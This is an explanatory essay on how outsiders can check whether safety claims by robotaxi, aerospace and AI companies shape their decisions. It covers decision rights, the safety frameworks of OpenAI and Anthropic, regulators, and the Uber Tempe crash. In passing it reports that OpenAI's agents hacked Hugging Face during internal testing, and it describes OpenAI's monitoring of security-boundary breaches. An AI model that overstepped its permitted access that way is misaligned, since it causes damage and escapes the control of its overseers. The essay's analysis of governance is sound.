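# How outsiders can tell whether a technology company's safety claims carry weight in its decisions

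## What decision rights are, and how a safety claim can fail to reach them

Companies that make driverless taxis, aircraft, rockets, delivery drones and advanced AI systems often say that safety comes first. This is the company's stated priority, meaning how it says it ranks safety against schedule, growth and profit. Whether that ranking has any effect depends on the company's decision rights, meaning who may propose, approve, carry out, stop and review a given decision. Regulators, investors, journalists, insurers and job candidates can read the stated priority on a website, but they usually have to piece together the decision rights from filings, policies, investigations and what staff say.

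### One launch, four steps

Suppose a driverless taxi company plans to open in a new city on 1 March. Its engineers have seen the cars brake late for pedestrians in heavy rain, and they want six more weeks of testing. The sales team has already promised the date to the airport. The head of safety writes a memo supporting the engineers. On 26 February the vice president for operations reads the memo and signs the release, and service starts on schedule.

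The vice president may well have been right. Heavy rain could be rare there in spring, and another six weeks might have turned up nothing. But the head of safety could only write a memo, so in this decision the company's claim to put safety first depended on the judgement of one operations executive.

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the decision process into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying out what has been ratified), and monitoring (measuring how the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly). They grouped initiation and implementation as "decision management", since the same people typically do both, and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesised that where managers do not bear most of the financial results of their choices,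 organisations survive by separating decision management from decision control, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision.

The head of safety can be missing from any of the steps. At initiation, sales fixed the city and the date before anyone asked about rain, so the safety staff ended up arguing for a delay instead of helping to set the plan. At ratification, the right to be consulted let the head of safety give an opinion but not control the outcome. The absence is easier to overlook at implementation. The release might require the cars to stay off the road in heavy rain, but a shift manager in operations then decides each evening what counts as heavy. At monitoring, someone has to count the near misses and judge whether they should affect the vice president's bonus. If operations counts them itself, the safety staff may learn of problems late.

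In this scheme, stopping a launch beforehand means refusing to ratify it, and stopping it afterwards means interrupting implementation. A company can grant one of these powers without the other, which is a reason to treat stop authority (the right to delay, block or halt a launch, a test or an operation) as a decision right of its own. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, which is the ratification step. Stop authority belongs to a Safety and Security Committee, which sits in the non-profit that controls the company and may halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

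Fama and Jensen were concerned with investors, who bear the financial risk of managers' decisions. Their theory does not cover people a product might injure, such as a pedestrian, and a board that approves launches on behalf of shareholders may want a launch more than the engineers do. Having different people propose and approve decisions therefore does not ensure safety. A forceful chief executive also does not prove that this separation is missing. Fama and Jensen expected that most such executives seem dominant because they work well with the controls around them.

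### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

Suppose the company now adds the head of safety to the list of people who must sign. That gives the post formal authority, the written right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished this from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and traced the difference to information. In their model, a boss holds the right to decide and a subordinate looks into possible projects. Either can learn what the projects are worth, but learning takes effort. If the boss has learned this, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposes. Otherwise the subordinate has real authority, because the boss accepts the proposal. She does so because a blind choice could turn out worse, and because their interests are similar enough that the proposal probably does her some good.

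In an invented example, the boss has a one in five chance of understanding the options and the subordinate has a nine in ten chance. The boss's own judgement then settles 20 per cent of the decisions. In another 72 per cent (nine-tenths of the remaining four-fifths), she approves what the subordinate proposes. In the last 8 per cent, neither knows enough, and in the model nothing goes ahead. A real launch may go ahead even then, because a promised date can make launching the default.

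Job titles can lead an outsider to overestimate or underestimate a person's influence on a decision. A head of safety who must sign off on a launch, but who relies on the launch team's summary of the test results, may not know enough to judge the decision independently. A junior engineer with no formal decision rights may settle the matter because nobody else understands the braking data.

A veto can even reduce what its holder learns. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a subordinate may tell his boss less if she can overrule him and their aims differ enough, because he fears how she will use the information. A launch team has a similar motive to keep its doubts out of the file when a safety officer has a veto. All of this is theory, and it doesn't establish how often safety officers sign without knowing enough. But it gives outsiders a reason to ask who signs, what that person had seen by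 then, and how long they had had the information.

### Structure for appearance

Aghion and Tirole assume that people in an organisation use the authority they have. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations create so many posts, policies and programmes. They answered partly that laws, professions and public opinion come to treat certain structures as the mark of a responsible organisation, so adopting them brings legitimacy, support and resources whether or not they do any good. In one of their examples, organisations took on safety professionals and programmes once these were established and backed by law and public opinion.

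A structure that a company adopts to gain legitimacy may get in the way of its daily work. Meyer and Rowan call the common response decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the structure but works much as before, with little contact between the two. The signs they describe include vague goals, ceremonial inspections and data on results that disappear from view. Hospitals, in their account, treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. A robotaxi company could decouple its safety reviews from its decisions by publishing the number of reviews it held while keeping no record of the launches they changed.

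They expected organisations in one industry to have similar formal structures but to differ a good deal in practice, so comparing published committees and charts may not show an outsider which companies listen to their safety staff. They also expected organisations to rely most on accepted structures when their output is hard for others to judge, and gave research and development units as an example. Developers of advanced AI seem to fit that description.

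Meyer and Rowan's article illustrates its propositions mostly with examples from schools, hospitals and public agencies, and does not test them on technology companies. They also took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall. Staff who believe in a structure may work informally to make up for what it fails to deliver, and a safety committee set up for appearances could gain influence that way.

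### Gaps that nobody intended

Meyer and Rowan held that the good faith people show inside a decoupled organisation is "in no way fraudulent". Many gaps between a safety claim and a launch also arise without deceit, and schedule pressure is probably the most familiar cause. Aghion and Tirole listed urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, because the superior has no time for a thorough look. Overload has the same effect. They remarked that company directors who get involved only once the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. A head of safety who receives the test file on 24 February for a launch on 1 March is in a similar position, even if nobody planned it.

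Knowledge also gets lost as it passes up through a company. Fama and Jensen call detailed information that is hard to pass from one person to another "specific knowledge", and in complex organisations people at every level hold some of it. The engineer who sat in the car in the rain knows something that isn't captured by an average braking distance on a slide. Even if everyone between that engineer and the vice president summarises honestly, the vice president may sign without understanding the fault. For this reason, Fama and Jensen expected an effective board to seek information from lower-level managers as well as from the executives who report to it.

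Some decisions have no clear owner. Meyer and Rowan observed that parties from governments down to individual teachers may all say they decide what a school teaches. The opposite can happen in a company, where each department believes another has checked the rain problem. Elaborate governance does not necessarily help. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, its founders held 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and an independent trust could appoint most of the directors. Yet Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Other company policies may answer that question, so an outsider should check them before concluding that nobody owns the decision.

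Good faith matters a great deal in assigning blame, but it is a weaker guide to how a company will handle its next launch, because a sincere chief executive with an overloaded safety officer can produce the same result as a cynical one.

### Who else has to agree

A company's internal decision rights matter less in industries where a public body must also give approval. The rules below apply in the United States.

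Robotaxi companies get permission to operate mainly from states. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy driverless vehicles. New rules open the permit system to heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union is challenging those rules in court, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists that state's limits: Tesla may run up to 5,000 driverless cars in Clark County in its first year, Waymo and Aviari may run up to 1,000 each, and none may serve the airport without separate authorisation from the county. Federal regulators have a smaller role before launch. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and they need an exemption only for designs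 that depart from them. In July 2026 regulators cleared some robotaxis without steering wheels, as ABC News reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), and Amazon's Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Local transport officials want more say, as Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* after an incident at a San Diego trolley station. After a crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, and the state can suspend a permit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may also examine crashes it selects.

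In aerospace, outside approval comes earlier and covers more. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, although the manufacturer's own employees do part of the checking on the agency's behalf. Drone delivery companies need FAA approval to operate. A private rocket company needs an FAA launch licence, but the FAA's review focuses on danger to the public and property, so the agency does not vouch for the rocket as it does for an airliner. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA and can compel evidence, investigates civil aircraft accidents, whereas a rocket company often leads the inquiry into its own mishap under FAA oversight. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the board was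 pressing Congress to reconcile rival House and Senate air safety measures.

AI developers can release a model without any federal approval. An executive order of June 2026 set up government vetting of the most advanced models for national security risks, for up to a month before release, but developers choose whether to take part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the vetting framework. Without it, outsiders would be unable to judge what a favourable result means. In September the leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert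 and Kinnard, 2026). The accord creates no public authority with mandatory access or penalties, as Vellante (2026) pointed out in *The AI control gap*. Some laws require developers to disclose and report information, but that does not mean developers need permission to release a model. Congress has considered going further, but by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

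No standing federal board investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates air accidents. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI published its own findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a contractor from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A bill before Congress would create a review board for cyber and AI matters (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). For now, safety in AI depends more on who has the right to make decisions inside the company than it does in aviation, where a regulator also makes some of them.

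### The order of work

An outsider who wants to know whether safety staff can change a launch should start with what the company has bound itself to do, since the wording often identifies the decision and who makes it. The next steps are to find out which managers set the safety staff's work, pay and continued employment, and then whether anyone has used the power to stop a launch and what happened next. The outsider can then examine the board, which stands above the executives who can override a safety objection, and then budgets, schedules and staffing, which indicate whether the safety staff have the means to use their rights. Investigations and insiders' testimony come after these because they are easier to interpret once the outsider knows how the company says it decides. Research on which of these signals predict safer conduct helps the outsider weigh them. The last step is to combine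 them, giving the most weight to actions that a company without the claimed priority would find too burdensome to imitate.

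## Finding what the company has bound itself to do

A company that says "safety comes first" has bound itself to nothing, because no launch, however hasty, would clearly break the promise. Its more exact commitments are in permits, prospectuses and company policies. AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Five questions help an outsider tell a commitment from a slogan:

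1. Which decision does it govern?
2. What triggers it?
3. Who decides that the trigger has occurred?
4. What must then happen?
5. Who can enforce the commitment, and who can change it?

The robotaxi company in the earlier example could have answered most of these questions with two written rules. First, it would not open in a new city until the head of safety had confirmed in writing that its cars brake in time for pedestrians in heavy rain. Second, the chief executive could overrule the head of safety, but only in writing and with a copy to the board. Under these rules, the vice president could not have signed the release alone on 26 February, and a journalist could have asked to see the confirmation or the override. The company could still have deleted both rules a week before the launch. If the state had written the same condition into the operating permit, it would still have applied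 after the deletion, and the company could have lost its permit for ignoring it.

A company commits itself when it writes "will" or "must", but not when it writes "may", "aim" or "strive", and a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" leaves the company to decide what it has promised. Some companies say which of their statements are binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining a Frontier Safety Roadmap but describes the goals in it as "not hard commitments". An outsider can hold Anthropic to publishing the roadmap and reporting whether it met the goals, but not to meeting them.

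### A strong clause and a weak one

OpenAI has published a good example of each. The strong clause is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The policy tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High threshold and a more dangerous Critical threshold for each area. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

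OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains a weak clause. In it, OpenAI states that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" when it assesses risks or decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

| Question | OpenAI on halting development | OpenAI on outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision? | Whether to go on developing a model | How to assess a risk, or whether safeguards suffice |
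| What triggers it? | The model reaches a Critical threshold | Nothing in particular |
| Who decides that the trigger has occurred? | OpenAI, with advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group | Nobody needs to |
| What must then happen? | Development stops until OpenAI has specified safeguards to a Critical standard | Nothing |
| Who can enforce or change it? | OpenAI can change it; the policy is voluntary | OpenAI can change it; California can penalise breaches of the document |

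The halting clause lets OpenAI resume development once it has specified suitable safeguards, and nobody outside the company has to agree that they are suitable. *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that OpenAI made this judgement itself for Astra, its first Critical model. But because the clause names a decision and a consequence, an outsider can ask whether development stopped, when it resumed, and what safeguards OpenAI had specified by then. The clause on experts gives outsiders nothing similar to check, because a company would comply with it whether it consulted fifty experts or none.

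The *Frontier Governance Framework* is easier to enforce than the voluntary document because OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements. Breaching it exposes the company to penalties under California law, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out. But the promise to halt appears only in the voluntary document. A law that punishes broken promises can encourage vague ones, because a company's lawyers have reason to write "may" if breaking a "will" could lead to a fine. An outsider who finds a strong commitment should check which document it is in before relying on it.

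### What the law makes companies assign or disclose

When a company leaves one of the five questions open, the answer is sometimes in the law. American aviation law goes furthest in making a particular person responsible. Under Part 5 of the FAA's rules, an airline must have a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking the fixes. The airline must also name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff for them, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. It must state which levels of management may accept a safety risk.

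Part 5 makes someone who already has power answerable for safety, so that this person cannot later say the safety department was in charge. It doesn't give safety staff a veto. The head of safety in the robotaxi example could not have filled the accountable role, because that post controlled neither the budget nor the fleet. The rule also requires a code of ethics making clear that safety is the organisation's highest priority, so finding that statement in the code of a company it covers reveals nothing about that company in particular.

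Airlines have had to comply with Part 5 since 2018. In 2024 the FAA extended it to charter operators, air tour companies and manufacturers that hold both the design and production certificates for an aircraft. Existing charter operators have until 28 May 2027 to comply. The rule also covers drone delivery companies that fly under the same kind of certificate as charter operators, but it doesn't cover rocket launches.

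The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The Act also provides for a nominated individual, who is responsible for the safety information the company gives the authorities and can face prosecution if the company misleads them. This role is narrower than the accountable executive's, because the nominated individual need not have any power to take cars off the road. Much of the Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots from spring 2026.

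A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving concentrates on the manufacturer's processes. It would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. They would then have to monitor their vehicles on the road and report safety problems. Negotiators agreed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote that June. A rule the forum adopts does not take effect everywhere. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a company could operate robotaxis without approval under the UN regulation, so outsiders need to know which rules apply in the country concerned.

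California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires each large AI developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the internal governance for implementing them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

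The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring those risks and for providing assurance, and must give the people responsible suitable resources. The Act's duties for these developers took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. The Commission's AI Office receives signatories' full safety frameworks, but the public may get only a summary. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as that summary.

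The same document shows how little a company may disclose about who is responsible. OpenAI names one legal entity as responsible for compliance in California and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. For further detail, it refers readers to the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. Regulators can use this to identify which entity to pursue, but it gives a job candidate almost no help in finding out which executive would have to answer for a bad launch.

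Anthropic (2026) has divided its commitments in a similar way. Its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. Legal requirements may expand. New York has passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, and in June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress codify the state laws federally, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Until then, the two companies can rewrite their most demanding promises. Both have revised their policies before, and outsiders can follow those changes.

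### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not put in place the safety measures the policy required for them. The commitment answered the first four questions well. It covered training and release, applied when safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, made Anthropic the judge of that, and required work to wait. It was weak on the fifth question, because Anthropic could change the policy.

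Anthropic kept the commitment through the first big revision, in October 2024, but dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding. For example, a developer of AI that could automate AI research should make a strong argument that even its own most privileged insiders could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

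Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

That argument has force. A pause that merely hands the lead to a less careful rival could leave the public worse off, and a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to withdraw it openly beforehand. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors. Every other developer can make it too, and if each waits for the others, nobody pauses, even if all would prefer a general pause. Whether or not Anthropic is right about the race, outsiders can no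 longer predict from the policy alone that it will stop if its safeguards fall short, as they could before February 2026. They now also have to know how Anthropic sees its rivals.

The change became part of a wider dispute in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The organisers mainly accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they cited the dropped pause commitment as evidence. The critics have some support in Anthropic's policy, where the company writes that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to automate research. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people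 who want AI to advance faster, so the number is poor evidence of how many wanted Anthropic to keep its promise to pause.

Anthropic still has two commitments to delay, which weakens the critics' case if it implies that none are left. Both are in Appendix A of version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, and concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

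The first commitment applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Under a further clause, if a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily any delay.

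Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model with inadequate safeguards, and a rival with weaker safeguards is two months behind. Neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic has no secure lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop. Under version 3.4 it may continue, although it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover. The remaining commitments therefore leave out a close race with a careless rival, when commercial pressure would be greatest.

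Anthropic replaced some of the lost restraint with disclosure and internal approval. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing those risks with the risks other developers create, the board and Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic would probably need that approval in the example above. The trust is only consulted on changes to the policy itself, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose and the board approves.

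### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's promise to halt still stands, at least on paper. The company last revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the new version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk. When OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

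Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one and lists several omissions besides the promise to halt. The Safety Advisory Group is no longer responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether the safeguards suffice. The newer document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* also covers models in internal use. This gap matters because OpenAI's agents caused the damage in the Hugging Face incident during internal testing.

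In other respects the newer framework is broader. It covers any incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses, a much lower threshold than the thousands of casualties in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It restricts release as well, since OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. The most dangerous tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, but OpenAI does not have to stop developing a model that reaches it. It is therefore fair to call the newer framework "narrower" in its consequences for development, but not in the harms it covers.

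The gap between the two texts leads the coalition to seriously doubt OpenAI's commitment to the promises that appear only in the voluntary one. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because companies commonly promise more in voluntary policies than in documents that carry penalties, and a company may still follow the more demanding policy. Not For Private Gain itself credits OpenAI with pausing some training and evaluation as Astra approached the Critical threshold.

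Its complaint that the *Preparedness Framework* is out of date is harder to answer. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and to update it before any model reached a Critical level so that the necessary safeguards would be written down. By September 2026, a Critical model was ready for release, but the framework was 17 months old and still described the company as it was before its restructuring. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in practice, but outsiders could not compare them with a standard the company had set in advance.

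After the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would "evolve" its *Preparedness Framework* (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Axios reported that a rewrite was under way (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In late September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its practices for safe training (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). On 18 November, it published another account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have released a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* itself.

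For now, some of OpenAI's most exact commitments are in a blog post. The August announcement describes a system that monitors training and testing involving tools. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule specifies a clear trigger, who judges the alarm, a deadline and a consequence, which is more than many formal policies do. But OpenAI describes it as the "current implementation", and the procedure for changing the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a published log, does not apply to a blog post.

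### Learning or retreat

Early safety policies rest on guesses, so companies have good reasons to revise them as they gain experience. But a company can describe almost any loosening as something it has learned, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change is justified.

Anthropic says it will strive to avoid lowering a goal in its roadmap simply because it is "unable to achieve" it. Outsiders can apply a similar test to firmer commitments by asking whether the company's stated reason for changing a rule would still hold if the old rule had been easy to meet. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between its full assessments from three months to six. Its stated reason was that the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness and better methods. That reason comes from experience with the rule, and current or former staff could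 confirm or dispute it. The change also saved the company work, but that alone doesn't mean it weakened its commitment.

The timing of a change can cast doubt on a reasonable explanation for it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which was then called ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions than from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time. The argument may be sound, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company would have had less to gain from the change.

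It also helps to check what a company adds when it removes a commitment. The February 2026 revision replaced a duty to stop with duties to explain, so the public learns more about Anthropic's reasoning but has less protection if that reasoning is bad. Later versions strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic restricted the fully unredacted reports, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read, to a group of at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version omits something important.

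Changes to a definition deserve as much attention as changes to a promise, because they can alter when the promise applies. The July version clarified that rapid progress does not meet the threshold for automated research if AI tools are only keeping it from slowing down. If AI doubles the speed of research while other obstacles halve it, overall progress stays level, and the model is not "highly capable" on that measure. Anthropic reasons that the trend could well continue without accelerating in such a case, and says it designed the threshold to detect runaway self-improvement. Both points are sensible, but the commitments to delay in Appendix A may take effect later than some readers of the earlier wording would have expected.

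A company can also back away from its commitments by leaving a policy unchanged after events have made it outdated. OpenAI did not weaken the wording of the *Preparedness Framework* between April 2025 and the release of Astra, but it still had not written the most important part, the safeguards for a Critical model. Its conduct in August was in some ways stricter than its written policy. If the new framework turns those practices into lasting rules, with triggers and consequences that outsiders can check, the delay will look like learning under pressure. A new framework that keeps the monitoring but drops the promise to halt would be harder to defend.

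Outsiders should base these comparisons on the full texts and keep dated copies, because a company's summary of its changes may be brief. Anthropic's log lists five explanations for the modest edits of July 2026, but has just two sentences and a link for the February version, which removed the promise to pause.

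## Tracing whom the safety staff report to

Even an exact commitment depends on the people who apply it. Someone at the robotaxi company has to confirm that its cars brake in time in heavy rain, and that confirmation is less reliable if the executives who want the launch also control that person's career. An outsider can check this by tracing the reporting line, the chain of managers who decide what a person works on, how much they are paid and whether they keep their job.

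Suppose the head of safety reports to the vice president for operations, who decides her bonus each December. In February she asks for six more weeks of testing, which would delay his launch. Even without a threat from him, she knows the request could reduce her bonus, so she may soften her memo or save her objections for a worse problem. An outsider who later obtained the softened memo would not learn from it how strongly she had objected.

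### Four facts to establish

| What to find out | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the most senior person whose only job is safety? | Executive biographies, appointment announcements, job notices | A title that combines safety with operations, research or legal work |
| Who sets that person's pay and can dismiss them? | Appointment announcements, job notices, annual filings to shareholders | A second, advisory manager who has no say over pay |
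| Can that person reach the board without going through the chief executive? | Board committee charters, annual filings, company safety reports | A regular slot at board meetings, but always with the chief executive in the room |
| Do the people whom safety staff review also manage them? | Investigation dockets, penalty notices, testimony, union surveys | A new organisation chart that staff do not yet follow |

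The word "only" in the first question rules out many impressive titles. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy. Kaplan was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. As a co-founder, he can resist pressure that might silence a hired safety manager, but he also helped lead the research that the policy governs. If nobody at a company works only on safety, that is itself important evidence about how much weight its safety claims carry.

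Pay is harder to trace. Companies listed in the United States publish a proxy statement before each annual meeting, but it usually gives detailed pay for only about five top executives, and the head of safety is seldom one of them. Job ads are often more useful because many name the manager the job reports to. Candidates can also ask why their predecessor left and who decided their predecessor's bonus.

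Answering the fourth question usually requires inside evidence. After a major accident, the NTSB opens a public docket, a file that can include interviews, company policies and reports on how the company worked. Testimony can also help. For example, *Senate Hearing 118-726*, published by the U.S. Senate, records testimony from three members of a panel that had spent a year examining Boeing. There is much less evidence about private companies that have never had a serious accident, so outsiders may have to rely on job notices and former staff.

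### Uber before and after the Tempe crash

An outsider trying to trace whom the safety staff reported to at Uber's self-driving division in early 2018 would not have got past the first question. On the evening of 18 March that year, one of the division's test cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

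The investigators also named several contributing factors. The division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), assessed risks inadequately, supervised its vehicle operators poorly and did too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The investigators attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. They also cited two factors outside the company, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

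ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was also the safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. ATG had no formal safety plan or document assigning responsibility for assessing risk. It did have a list of core values, which the NTSB described as statements of intent.

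The division had rules, including a ban on phones, but operations policed itself. Cameras in the cars faced the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators from the recordings who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

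Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. ATG then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both tasks to one person. It called this an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but found that the remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. She also no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or remind her of her duties.

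ATG had already weakened the other protections. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, but ATG switched it off in self-driving mode because Volvo's radar and ATG's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. ATG's software also delayed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to let a false alarm clear or the operator take over. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

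Each of these choices had a practical reason. Together they made one person's attention the last protection for anyone crossing the road, and nobody had the separate job of assessing their combined effect. One employee sent managers a warning before the crash, but ATG had no safety department to act on it. The head of operations was badly placed to act on it, since operations benefited from a rule that put more cars on the road with the same staff. A safety department might still have approved the single operator, but it would at least have had to give a reason that did not depend on the size of the fleet.

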